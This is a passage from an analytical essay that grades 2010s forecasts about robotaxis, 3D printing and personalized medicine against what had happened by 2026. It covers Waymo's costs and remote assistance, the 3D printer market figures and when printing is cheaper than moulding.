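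Equipment costs also favor robotaxis over private cars. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars driving 4 million miles a week, or around 69,000 miles a year each, six times as many as the average American car. If the sensors and computers cost $50,000 (a made-up figure) and lasted five years, they would add about 14 cents a mile to the cost of running a robotaxi and about 87 cents a mile for an average private car.

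Ownership also makes mistakes easier to contain. After the construction-zone incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving across its fleet, then updated every affected car within two weeks. According to its recall report, it had no owners or dealers to notify because it owned all 3,871 vehicles. If it had sold them, it would have had to tell thousands of customers that their cars could no longer use the freeway.

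This reasoning explains why the first companies to remove the driver kept their cars instead of selling them, but it doesn't rule out private driverless cars later. Cheaper sensors would weaken the cost argument, and Tesla already sells private cars with driver assistance that it hopes to develop into full autonomy.

### What does remote assistance do, and what happened when the power failed?

A taxi company can also keep staff on call for the rare situations its software can't resolve. When a Waymo car signals for help, a remote worker looks at the scene and gives advice, which the software can use or reject. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars.

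So few people can help so many cars because most requests come at different times. If cars stopped for help at the rate Hubbard found in California, about 4 times per 100 rides, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would lead to 16,000 stops a week, or fewer than 100 an hour for 70 workers. The workload may be several times higher, since cars can also receive advice while moving, but it would still be manageable on a normal day.

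On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for some hours that worked. But as the blackout lasted into the evening, the cars sent staff more requests for confirmation than they could handle at once, according to a Waymo manager's testimony to city supervisors, reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its service was young, and that the step had worked in smaller power cuts.

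City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, and one car can stop many times. People had to go out and move cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled Waymos blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold.

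The blackout exposed a weakness that the safety statistics don't capture. Stopping to request help is worthwhile when a single car does it, because a short delay is better than a possible crash. But hundreds of cars waiting at once block traffic, and the city has to clear them. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He suspected that the industry had poor systems for queuing and sorting requests once they exceeded the number of staff.

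Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation, but other unusual events can still trap many cars together. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED (2026), and the mayor asked for the state's rules to change.

Remote workers' advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The software could have rejected the advice but did not. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer.

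### Money and trust

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (February 2016) warned that the public reaction to a crash by an immature driverless car could be strong enough to stop the industry. The closest test of that warning came in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which braked but struck her. The car's software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is normally the right response to a crash, but this dragged her about 20 feet.

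Cruise's response to the crash damaged trust in the company more than the crash itself did. California suspended its driverless permit three weeks after the crash and accused the company of withholding the video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident. Its chief executive resigned. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on robotaxis by the time it disbanded Cruise, and said it was stopping because of the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

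RAND's warning therefore came true for Cruise but not for the industry, since Waymo kept operating and expanded during the same months. Crash rates cannot show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous, because Cruise's mileage is missing from the record.

Other competitors had already left for financial reasons. When Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and concluded that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021, five months before John Zimmer's deadline. Waymo survived partly because its backers could keep funding it. It raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026, 17 years after it began as a Google project. Meeting the dates promised in the mid-2010s depended on investors willing to accept years of losses as well as on the technology.

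### Could driverless cars have made up 10% of American cars by 2025?

No crash or funding problem was needed to sink the World Economic Forum's forecast. It required about 26 million driverless cars, and in March 2015 a forecaster could have looked up that Americans had bought about 16.5 million new cars and light trucks the year before. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

$$\frac{26\ \text{million}}{16.5\ \text{million a year}} \approx 1.6\ \text{years}$$

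Every new car sold in the United States for about 19 months would have had to be driverless, starting in mid-2024 at the latest.

New technologies spread gradually, so a gradual rise is a fairer test. If driverless cars had gone on sale at the start of 2016, within months of the survey, and their share of new car sales had risen in a straight line, that share would have had to reach almost a third by the end of 2025 for the total to reach 26 million. If sales had started in 2020, the share would have had to reach more than half. At the worldwide sales that IHS had forecast for 2025, reaching 26 million would take over a century.

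A software update that made existing cars driverless could get around this arithmetic, and Musk promised Tesla owners something like this. But Tesla had sold fewer than 10 million cars worldwide by the end of 2025, so even if all of them had been in America and become driverless overnight, they would have made up less than 4% of the country's fleet.

The forecast would have been more achievable if it had been about miles driven. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If each robotaxi drove 69,000 miles, about 4.3 million of them could cover a tenth of that. Factories could have built that many, since it is roughly three months of national car sales. But many of the miles would be driven without passengers, and Waymo's actual fleet was about a thousand times too small.

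### Which causes had people named in advance?

Most of these obstacles had been reported before 2018. In August 2014 the journalist Lee Gomes wrote in MIT Technology Review that Google's car depended on detailed maps and that Google had not tested it in snow. Kalra and Paddock cited his article when they warned that bad weather and complex streets might prove too difficult for driverless cars. Ford, Lyft, Honda and General Motors all published their target dates after RAND had described the mileage problem, and none met its target in full and on time. RAND's formula was little help in predicting how long the problem would take to overcome, because it gave a number of miles and nobody in 2016 knew how many cars would be driving them.

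Forecasters did anticipate the limited service area. Volvo and Ford both based their plans on one, although Volvo meant to hand its cars over to customers. But most of the Forum's respondents chose a date that simple arithmetic about the car fleet showed was almost impossible.

Nissan was the one early advocate of remote assistance among the carmakers. In January 2017 it presented a system, based on NASA technology, in which call-centre staff would guide cars around obstacles they could not handle alone. The forecasts did not consider a city-wide emergency in which all the cars would call for help at once. Before the San Francisco blackout, Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matthew Wansley had urged companies and local officials to plan for remote staff being overwhelmed, but by then the cars were already in service.

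## How did the forecasts about 3D printing turn out, and why?

3D printing was already a business in 2010, when nobody could hire a driverless car. Charles Hull patented the first method in 1986 and founded 3D Systems that year, and engineers had used such machines to make prototypes ever since. Most forecasts about driverless cars were therefore about when the technology would work, while those about 3D printing were about how widely it would spread, and above all whether people would have printers at home.

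By the early 2010s home printing looked plausible because early patents had expired. RepRap, a volunteer project launched in 2005, gave away designs for a cheap printer, and its founder, Adrian Bowyer, says the cost of printing fell by a factor of about 100. According to Newsweek's *The 3-D Printing Bubble May Have Burst*, the share prices of 3D Systems and its rival Stratasys both peaked on 3 January 2014, then fell by more than 92% and 86% respectively over the next two years. All twelve forecasts graded below were made within two years of that peak.

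### How many 3D printers do people buy in a year?

Published counts of yearly 3D printer sales differ by a factor of three or more. 3D Printing Journal's *AM market forecasts from 12 years ago* puts them above 1 million but well below 2 million. *China’s 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale* reports that Chinese customs recorded exports of 5.03 million printers in 2025, up 33% from 2024.

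The customs figure is the better one. Those exports were worth $1.6 billion, or about $320 each, which is what a real desktop printer costs, so toys and printing pens probably didn't inflate the count. The finances of Bambu Lab, the Shenzhen company that leads the market, also support the customs figure. Formnext's *Uneven growth in a maturing industry* reports that the company forecasts revenue of more than €1 billion, and CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) puts its share of shipments of printers under $2,500 at 37%. If the world bought only 2 million printers a year, Bambu Lab would sell about 740,000 and need about €1,350 in revenue from each. Its cheapest models cost a fraction of that, even with plenty of printing plastic included.

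Sales estimates and export counts were also close when the market was small. The consultancy Wohlers Associates estimated that 528,952 desktop printers were sold in 2017, according to Fabbaloo's *Wohlers Issues 2018 Report*, and the customs series has about 535,000 exports for that year.

Exports don't exactly match sales. Fear of American tariffs may have brought some purchases forward in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tariff fears caused a surge in entry-level 3D printer sales*, so some of the year's exports may have sat in warehouses. But the customs count leaves out printers sold inside China or made elsewhere. A fair estimate of 2025 sales is between 5 and 6 million printers.

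The figure for 2026 will be higher. China exported 3.62 million printers in the first half of the year, according to *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. In the report, the founder of an industry website says 8 million is possible for the full year. *China exported 2.46 million 3D printers in four months* gives the total for January to April. The growth rates published for the two periods (90.2% and 44.7%) are hard to reconcile, but both totals work out to roughly 600,000 printers a month.

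Estimates of the industry's revenue also differ. ASTM (2026), the standards body that now publishes the annual Wohlers Report, put 2025 revenue at $24.2 billion, up 10.9%, including printing services, machines, materials and software. A rival firm, AM Research, counted $16 billion, according to *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again*. It makes sense to judge Wohlers Associates by its own revenue figures, and the gap between the two estimates doesn't change any other forecaster's grade.

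### Twelve forecasts

Gartner, a technology research firm, made the boldest forecasts. It expected manufacturers to ship more than 2.3 million printers in 2018 (Gartner, 2014) and, eleven months later, more than 5.6 million in 2019 (Gartner, 2015). Wohlers Associates, which specialised in the industry and surveyed its manufacturers every year, forecast revenue rather than shipments. It published its best-known forecast in May 2012 (Wohlers Associates, 2012), though people often date it to 2013. *3D printing, additive manufacturing poised to grow 4X in 2018* (Laser Focus World, 2014) reported a more aggressive Wohlers forecast from 2014. The research firm Lux built its own model of the market for *Led by Auto, Medical and Aerospace, 3D Printing to Grow*, a summary from May 2013. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, published an estimate of economic impact the same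 month.

In September 2013 Mike McNamara, head of technology at the British supermarket chain Tesco, said that shoppers would soon see 3D printers in its stores, according to 3D Printing Journal's *Tesco predicted that over the next few years you will see 3D*. That month the investment adviser the Motley Fool claimed that 3D printing would close 112,000 Chinese factories. Tim Laseter and Jeremy Hutchison-Krupat, two professors at the University of Virginia's business school, quoted and rejected that claim in strategy+business' *A Skeptic’s Guide to 3D Printing*. The table also includes their own forecast.

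A market-size forecast counts as met if the market reached at least the predicted size by the deadline. This rule favors low forecasts, so the table also gives the actual figure.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Grade | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlers Associates, May 2012 | Revenue of $3.7 billion by 2015 and over $6.5 billion by 2019 | Met | $4.1 billion in 2014, about $11.9 billion in 2019 | Trend: 24 years of growth |
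| Lux Research, May 2013 | Revenue of $8.4 billion in 2025, with consumer uses a niche of $894 million | Met | $16 billion to $24.2 billion, mostly industrial | Mechanism: limits of materials and printing speed |
| McKinsey Global Institute, May 2013 | Economic impact "could" be $230 billion to $550 billion a year by 2025 | Too vague to grade | Nobody measures impact in this sense | Mechanism: cheaper, customised goods |
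| Tesco's head of technology, September 2013 | Printing in shops "over the next few years" | Missed | Nothing of the kind appeared | Anecdote: trials at head office |
| The Motley Fool, September 2013 | Printing will close 112,000 Chinese factories | Too vague to grade | No date given, and no sign of it | Mechanism: small workshops no longer at a disadvantage |
| Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat, late 2013 | Printing will not replace factories "anytime soon", and printers will get cheaper slowly, like gas ranges | Partly met | Factories unharmed, but printer sales grew very fast | Mechanism: experience curve and scale |
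| Wohlers Associates, 2014 | Revenue of $12.8 billion by 2018 and over $21 billion by 2020 | Met late | Nearly $12.8 billion in 2020, about $21.8 billion in 2024 | Trend: growth at the pace of the boom |
| Gartner, October 2014 | 2.3 million printers shipped in 2018 | Met late | Probably under 750,000 in 2018, and 3.8 million exported from China in 2024 | Trend: yearly doubling, helped by expired patents |
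| World Economic Forum survey, March 2015 | First 3D-printed car in production by 2025 | Partly met | Cars with printed chassis parts | Anecdote: General Electric's fuel nozzle |
| World Economic Forum survey, March 2015 | 5% of consumer products printed by 2025 | Missed | Far below 1% | Trend: growth in printer shipments |
| World Economic Forum survey, March 2015 | First transplant of a printed liver by 2025 | Missed | No such transplant | Anecdote: a printed vertebra |
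| Gartner, September 2015 | 5.6 million printers shipped in 2019 | Met late | Reached in 2025 or 2026 | Trend: yearly doubling |

Ten of the twelve can be graded. Two came true on time, which is two more than for driverless cars.

Tesco's forecast was a miss. It gave no exact deadline, but thirteen years is longer than any reading of "the next few years". The Motley Fool's forecast had no deadline at all, so a defender could always say it needs more time. McKinsey's estimate is also hard to test, because it was hedged with "could" and because McKinsey's measure of economic impact includes savings to users that never appear as anyone's revenue.

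### Were the revenue forecasts too low and the unit forecasts too high?

3D Printing Journal judged Gartner's forecasts absurd and the specialists' forecasts sensible or a little low. The specialists' early forecasts were certainly low. Wohlers Associates expected the industry to take in $3.7 billion in 2015, but it took in $4.1 billion in 2014, according to the firm's *Industry Grows to $4.1 Billion in 2014*. The firm's *Wohlers Report 2013 Reveals Continued Growth in 3D Printing and Additive Manufacturing* gives the 2013 edition's forecast of $10.8 billion by 2021, which the industry reached by 2019.

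The same firm's 2014 forecast, of more than $21 billion by 2020, was too high. Actual revenue that year was nearly $12.8 billion, according to Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2021 Finds 7.5% Growth in Additive* (2021). The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, since growth slowed to 7.5% in 2020 from an average of 27.4% over the previous ten years. But revenue was already behind in 2019, at about $11.9 billion, which was below the $12.8 billion expected for 2018. It passed $21 billion in 2024, for a delay ratio of 1.6.

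Wohlers Associates' forecast that revenue would rise from $3.07 billion in 2013 to $12.8 billion in 2018 required growth of 33% a year, almost exactly the 33.8% that the industry averaged between 2012 and 2014. The company had in effect assumed that the boom would last another five years. In 2012 it had expected growth to slow to around 21% a year and then 15%, but growth of about 27% made that forecast look too low.

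Some unit forecasts were also too low. Fox Business' *Revisiting my 3D printing takedown* reported in January 2015 that the research firm IDC expected only 310,000 printers to be sold in 2017. Actual sales were well over half a million. The date of a forecast and its assumed growth rate therefore explain the errors better than whether it was in dollars or units.

Gartner's October 2014 forecast that 3D printer shipments would double every year was accurate for 2015 but more than three times too high for 2018. It predicted 217,350 shipments for 2015, less than 1% below the actual 219,168 (Gartner, 2016). Sales of desktop printers roughly doubled in the two years to 2017 and then grew much more slowly, according to Wohlers Associates' *Wohlers Report 2019 Details Striking Range of Developments in Additive Manufacturing Worldwide*, which puts 2018 sales below about 750,000.

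Chinese exports of 3D printers passed 2.3 million no later than 2024, so the forecast of that number has a delay ratio of at most 2.4. The forecast for 2019 has a delay ratio of about 2.5. In December 2026, even the 6.7 million that Gartner had forecast in 2016 for 2020 looked attainable.

Gartner's spending forecast was much less accurate. It expected buyers to spend $13.4 billion on printers in 2018, or about $5,800 per machine. In 2025, buyers bought over twice as many printers as Gartner had forecast, but sales and servicing of machines brought in only about $6.3 billion because most of the printers were cheap.

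Lux, by contrast, forecast a total that looks far too low but got the growth rate almost exactly right. It expected the market to grow 10.8-fold, from $777 million in 2012 to about $8.4 billion in 2025. By Wohlers Associates' count, revenue grew 11-fold over that period, from $2.2 billion to $24.2 billion. Lux's starting figure was about a third of Wohlers's, presumably because Lux defined the industry more narrowly.

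Lux's consumer forecast is harder to judge because it counted printed goods, such as jewellery, while most consumer spending on 3D printing has gone on printers and plastic. Consumer printers and plastic made up between an eighth and a fifth of the industry in 2025, depending on whether the printers are valued at export or shop prices, while Lux expected a consumer share of a tenth. Lux was right that industrial uses would stay much bigger, but wrong about how much consumers would spend.

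### The printed car, the printed liver and the 5%

The most confident wrong forecasts came from the World Economic Forum's survey, in which 84.1% of respondents expected a printed car to be in production by 2025. Two months before the survey, in January 2015, Deloitte's *3D printing is a revolution* had noted that the big North American carmakers were not printing any final parts for production vehicles and had no plans to do so for the next two years.

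Whether a 3D-printed car went into production depends on how much of the car must be printed. Local Motors, an American start-up, printed the body and chassis of a two-seater called the Strati at a Chicago trade show in September 2014, but the company closed in early 2022 without putting the car into series production. The closest to a production model is the 21C, a hybrid sports car from the Californian company Czinger, with a planned run of 80. Much of its chassis is made of printed metal pieces, while the tyres, glass, battery and most of the rest are conventional. Several established carmakers also fit printed parts to expensive models.

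The forecast was partly met if a car with a largely printed structure counts toward it. But the Forum's document described a printer doing the work of a whole factory, and by that standard the forecast was missed, because nobody sells a car made that way.

No surgeon is known to have transplanted a printed liver. Patients have received simpler kinds of printed living tissue, including an outer ear grown from a woman's own cartilage cells in 2022 and a section of windpipe in South Korea in 2023. Cartilage can survive with hardly any blood supply, but liver cells die unless there is a capillary within a fraction of a millimetre. A printed liver therefore needs a dense network of vessels that a surgeon can connect to the patient's own, and it has to do hundreds of chemical jobs from the first day. The printed vertebra that accompanied the forecast, like a titanium implant, was a matter of getting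 a shape right, so it was very little evidence that a liver could be printed. Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat made roughly this point in 2013, when they called printing living cells "a far cry" from printing chess pieces.

The 5% forecast was far too high. Americans alone spend about $6 trillion a year on goods, and 5% of that is $300 billion, about twelve times what the whole world spent on 3D printing for every purpose in 2025. Counting every product that contains a printed part would raise the share a little. CONTEXT reported in July 2026 that Chinese manufacturers were buying metal printers to make titanium hinges for folding phones and titanium phone frames (*Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026)). But most things in a supermarket or a wardrobe contain no printed parts.

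### Why would a printer resemble a gas range?

Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat gave the most careful argument of the period, though part of it failed. They began with the experience curve. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright showed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage every time the total number built doubled. In the 1960s Bruce Henderson, founder of the Boston Consulting Group, extended the idea to the total cost of a product.

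How quickly something gets cheaper therefore depends on two numbers, the share $L$ by which cost falls with each doubling, and the time $T$ that a doubling takes. After $t$ years the cost is

$$C_t = C_0\,(1-L)^{t/T}$$

The professors took their examples from a Santa Fe Institute study of more than 60 technologies. The last column here follows from the formula.

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Years per doubling | Implied fall per year |
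|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives, 1989–2007 | 49% | 1.1 | 46% |
| Transistors on chips, 1969–2005 | 43% | 1.2 | 37% |
| Polystyrene, 1944–1968 | 16% | 3.5 | 5% |
| Gas ranges, 1947–1967 | 32% | about 20 | 2% |

The gas range's learning rate is twice that of polystyrene, but the range got cheaper more slowly because manufacturers doubled their total output only once in twenty years. Demand was limited because most kitchens already had a stove and few households want a second one.

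Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat expected 3D printers to behave the same way, partly because demand would be limited. An ordinary office printer handles nearly everything its owner wants on paper, but a 3D printer for one plastic may not work with another, none for the home could print metal, and running one took skill. Even with paper, people send their bigger jobs to a shop. The other reason was the cost of the parts. A printer's processor would keep getting cheaper, but the motors that move the print head were already far along their own curves, and the casing can't shrink unless the owner wants to print smaller things. They predicted "a significant but not earth-shattering slope" and slow doubling.

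The total number of 3D printers sold doubled much faster than predicted, at a pace much closer to the microchip's than to the gas range's. Suppose the world had bought 400,000 printers of all kinds by the end of 2014, a generous guess given that Gartner counted 108,151 that year. China exported about 8.8 million in 2024 and 2025 combined, enough to double the total four and a half times in eleven years, or about once every two and a half years. The true pace must have been faster, because this calculation leaves out everything sold in between.

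I think the mistake was to compare printer sales with microprocessor sales, which were always going to be much larger. Doubling time depends on growth relative to the total so far, and in 2013 the total for printers was tiny.

The forecasts did better on how fast prices would fall. A design studio that Newsweek interviewed had bought a $2,500 MakerBot during the boom and found that it constantly broke down. In 2026 the best-selling printer in the online shop of Creality, one of Bambu Lab's rivals, cost 1,899 yuan, or about $270. That is 89% less, a fall of at most 39% per doubling, compared with 32% for gas ranges. Two machines are thin evidence, and the newer one is much better, so the real improvement was larger than the drop in price. Still, printer prices did not fall the way transistor prices do. A start-up was already promising a $247 printer in 2013, so the lowest prices barely moved.

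The second half of their argument, about factories, was right. Printing lets a person make one object without a mould, but it doesn't remove the advantages of making a million. The professors noted that MakerBot charged $48 for a kilogram spool of plastic, while a moulding plant buys resin by the tanker at a fraction of the price. Spools now cost roughly $15 to $20, but the moulding plant still pays much less. All 3D printing in 2025 came to about 0.15% of the roughly $16 trillion in value that the world's manufacturers add each year.

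### When is printing cheaper than moulding?

Their point about scale can be written as a formula. To mould a part, a manufacturer pays for tooling once, a cost $F$, and then $m$ for each copy. Printing needs no tooling, but each copy costs more, say $p$. Printing $n$ copies is cheaper when

$$p\,n < F + m\,n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n < \frac{F}{p-m}$$

Deloitte expected printed parts to cost 10 to 100 times as much as conventional ones for the foreseeable future. In a hypothetical case where a mould costs $10,000 and each part costs 50 cents to mould, printing at ten times the cost per part, or $5, would be cheaper for runs below about 2,200 copies. At a hundred times, or $50, it would be cheaper only below about 200.

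Hearing aids are the extreme case. Every ear is different, so each shell is made only once, and no saving on the unit cost could pay for a mould. Manufacturers had switched almost entirely to printed shells before most of these forecasts appeared, and Deloitte estimated that 15 million printed hearing aids were in use by January 2015. Clear dental aligners are also custom-made, but the printer usually makes the tooling. A patient wears a series of slightly different trays, and for each one the manufacturer prints a model of the teeth and presses a sheet of plastic over it. This cuts $F$ to a few dollars, which makes a run of one affordable.

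Deloitte found that dental laboratories were still milling almost all permanent crowns, even though crowns look like the same kind of product. The formula assumes that the competing method needs a mould, but a milling machine carves each crown straight from a digital file. Printing therefore had no tooling cost to save, and it was slower, more expensive and lower in quality.

General Electric's fuel nozzle seems to break the rule, as the company had made 100,000 of the printed tips by 2021. Here $m$ was high because workers had to join about 20 pieces to make the conventional version, while the printed one is a single piece and about a quarter lighter. Once the old way of making a part costs as much as printing it, $p-m$ drops to zero or below, and moulding or assembly doesn't become cheaper at any volume. A lighter engine part also saves fuel for decades, which the formula leaves out. The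 same reasoning probably applies to the titanium phone hinge, since titanium is slow and wasteful to machine.

So the nozzle is poor evidence that cars would be printed. Much of a car is stamped steel and moulded plastic, for which $m$ is very low and $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands.

Spare parts were an intermediate case. Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat thought them perhaps the most promising industrial use in the near term, and a part that sells twice a year and whose mould has been lost fits the formula well. But for most spare parts, the manufacturer already has a mould and has paid for it, so printing has to cost less than moulding, storing and delivering one more copy, which is much harder. Deloitte's lead author spoke at a spare-parts conference in 2013 where about 30 of the companies in the room owned metal printers, and none admitted to having printed a spare part. Warranties and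 design rights were also obstacles.

McNamara's example for Tesco was a missing vacuum cleaner hose, which a shop would print while the customer did the shopping. Hoses are long, flexible and mass-produced, but cheap printers at the time made small, stiff objects and could take many hours to print something a few centimetres high. He was relying on a trial at head office, but timing a print would have been more informative.

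The formula also explains why home printers don't replace shops. A household may want only one fork, but the relevant $n$ is the number the factory makes, which is in the millions. Home printing is worthwhile when shops don't sell the object or when it has to fit something unusual.

### What does the home-printer revival change?

For several years the sceptics about home 3D printing looked right. 3D Systems stopped making cheap printers in December 2015, and MakerBot, which Stratasys had bought for $403 million in stock, laid off a fifth of its staff twice in one year. City A.M.'s *What happened to the 3D printing revolution?* later called the consumer market "virtually non-existent".

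Then a group of companies in Shenzhen fixed the machines. Four Chinese brands (Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic) accounted for 88% of all printers shipped in early 2026, according to CONTEXT. Printers under $2,500 made up 54% of spending on 3D-printing hardware that quarter, and shipments were up 39% on a year earlier. Woodcock wrote in *Industrial shipments rebound as entry level surge continues* that the cheap end of the market was "making good on promises made over a decade ago". When Creality listed in Hong Kong in May, its shares opened at HK$33.80 against an offer price of HK$18.80, according to Xu (2026) in *Creality’s Listing*. Investors were just as keen on 3D Systems in 2013, so Creality's share price proves little.

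Industry sources told Cailian Press (财联社) that the causes are cheaper components, machines that calibrate themselves and detect their own failures, and large libraries of ready-made designs. Bambu Lab's library has nearly 3 million. These libraries let people print objects without designing them on a computer, which most people can't do.

Gartner had described much of this in 2014. It expected sales to take off once printers could "plug and print", with automatic levelling and materials matched to the machine, and it warned that early hobbyists would hate the closed systems. Bambu Lab's printers read a chip in each spool and adjust themselves. Gartner was right about what would drive sales, but its forecast of yearly doubling started about five years too early. In 2019 its unit forecasts would have been judged wrong, and 3D Printing Journal still called them ridiculous years later because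 it used too low a count of printers. Customs figures show that the forecast growth did happen, but later than Gartner predicted.

The revival doesn't mean that printers have become household appliances, because CONTEXT's cheap category includes printers bought by professionals and by "print farms", workshops that run hundreds or thousands of small machines to make goods for sale. China has several thousand print farms with about 300,000 printers in total, and the largest has 15,000. They closely resemble the sewing factories that Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat described, where a bigger plant only has more people at identical machines, so a small one can compete. Farms suit products that sell in the hundreds, too few for a mould to pay for itself.

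Nobody publishes a count of the 3D printers in homes. The United States imported about 1.95 million from China in 2025, which would be about one for every 67 households if all of them had gone to homes, but some went to schools and print farms. Deloitte wrote in 2015 that 10–20% of homes "may have one, or want to have one" by 2020, which is too hedged to grade. It also expected owners to use their printers rarely, like a power drill.

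The drill comparison has held up quite well, although one Chinese manufacturer told 财联社 that a printer uses plastic worth its own price every year. The world spent about $1.3 billion on plastic for consumer printers in 2025. That is less than $150 for each printer China exported in the previous two years, and even less per printer if older machines are still running. The farms run their printers all day, so the typical home printer must use a good deal less than that.

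## How much of the personalized medicine forecast in the 2010s has arrived?

In 2010 the hopes for personalized medicine depended on a fall in the price of reading a person's genome, the roughly three billion letters of DNA in a human cell. Forecasters expected that once sequencing cost no more than an ordinary medical test, doctors would know which diseases a healthy person was likely to get and could act early. For someone already ill, doctors would pick a drug to suit the patient's genes or the mutations in the tumour. The forecasters were mostly right about the price but too optimistic about what doctors could do with the results.

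### Ten forecasts

Francis Collins, who led the public Human Genome Project and directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2009, made five of the ten forecasts graded below, one of them jointly. *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) and *A genome story* (Collins) looked back on the ten years since the first draft of the genome. USA Today interviewed him on 14 May 2014, according to NIH's *Your DNA enters the digital age* (2014), and Patheos' *Francis Collins and DNA* reprints his answers. *A New Initiative on Precision Medicine* (Collins and Varmus, 2015) introduced President Obama's programme to fund the field.

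Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, forecast that software would take over much of doctors' work. He gave dates for this in *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* in January 2012, and Liu (2012) reported a blunter talk that August in *Vinod Khosla*. Genohub (2014) described sequencing plans from the British government and Human Longevity, a company just launched by the genome pioneer Craig Venter.

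| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Grade | Delay ratio | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, April 2010 | Genetic prediction of disease becomes much more useful as the "missing heritability" turns up | April 2015 | Partly met | at least 3.3 | Mechanism: sequencing will find rare, powerful variants |
| Collins, June 2010 | A genome for $1,000 or less | June 2015 | Met | 0.7 | Trend: falling cost |
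| Khosla, January 2012 | A computer gives a useful second opinion on a diagnosis | January 2019 | Met late | about 1.6 | Mechanism: software can remember every record, test and drug |
| Khosla, January 2012 | A phone gives a far more accurate opinion than the average doctor of 2012 | January 2027 | Met | below 1 | Anecdote: IBM's Watson winning at Jeopardy! |
| Khosla, August 2012 | Machines could replace 80% of doctors | None | Too vague to grade | none | Mechanism: a machine need only beat the average doctor |
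| British government, December 2012 | Sequence up to 100,000 patients' genomes | December 2017 | Met late | 1.2 | None, beyond a budget of £100 million |
| Human Longevity, March 2014 | "Rapidly" reach 100,000 genomes a year | None exact | Missed | none | Mechanism: capacity of its new machines |
| Collins, May 2014 | Affordable sequencing for "most of us", which doctors consult before prescribing any of about 120 drugs | May 2024 | Partly met | at least 1.3 | None stated |
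| Collins, May 2014 | Reading all the DNA of a newly found cancer becomes the norm | May 2019 | Missed | at least 2.5 | Mechanism: it shows the outlook and the best treatment |
| Collins and Varmus, 2015 | A research group of a million Americans | None | Too vague to grade | none | Trend: cheaper sequencing, and smartphones |

Eight of the ten predictions about personalized medicine can be graded. Two came true on time, the same number as for 3D printing, but neither was about patients' health.

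Khosla's forecasts held up better than his reputation among doctors suggests. Websites that suggested diagnoses existed well before his 2019 deadline, but when researchers tested 23 of them in 2015, they listed the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time. Chatbots that could discuss a case sensibly arrived in late 2022 and 2023. In a 2024 experiment with 50 American doctors, the chatbot GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points higher on written cases than doctors using their usual reference sources, and later models are much stronger. A stricter test could require the same result with real patients in a clinic, which would leave his longer forecast open until January 2027.

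Khosla's best-known number, 80%, is the weakest part of his forecast. Liu asked where it came from. Khosla's January essay used it because 80% of doctors are, by definition, below the top 20%, so it was never an estimate of how many jobs software could do. The essay said only that a world mostly without doctors would come "eventually". *2030*, a set of slides by Khosla, gave a year, but its title ended with a question mark. The United States has more doctors now than it had in 2012. Khosla also told his audience that a driverless car was a hundred times more complex than diagnosis, yet Waymo opened its driverless service to the public two years before ChatGPT appeared.

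The British project finished a year late, in December 2018. It sequenced 100,000 genomes from about 85,000 people, including two from each cancer patient, one from healthy tissue and one from the tumour. Human Longevity never came close to sequencing 100,000 genomes a year and turned to selling detailed check-ups to wealthy customers.

The million-volunteer study, later named All of Us, was announced in 2015 without a target date, so the forecast can't be judged late. In 2018, STAT's *NIH's Francis Collins on gene-editing, his truck-driving aspirations* described the study as still on the verge of launching. By 2025 it had enrolled more than 800,000 people.

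Other well-known forecasts were too vague to include in the table. Collins told HealthDay in *Human genome turns 10* (2010) that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years", but did not say how anyone would recognise it. Leroy Hood, a biologist who helped invent automated DNA sequencing, predicted in the early 2010s that within ten years a cloud of billions of data points would surround every patient. Anyone with a fitness watch might already fit that description, though few doctors look at the data. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, argued in *The Creative Destruction of Medicine* (2012) that smartphones, sensors and sequencing would upend medicine, which describes a general trend rather than an event with a date.

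This section leaves out Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes's blood-testing company, for a different reason. Holmes told investors that her machines could already run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, which was a false claim about the present rather than a forecast. A jury convicted her of fraud in 2022.

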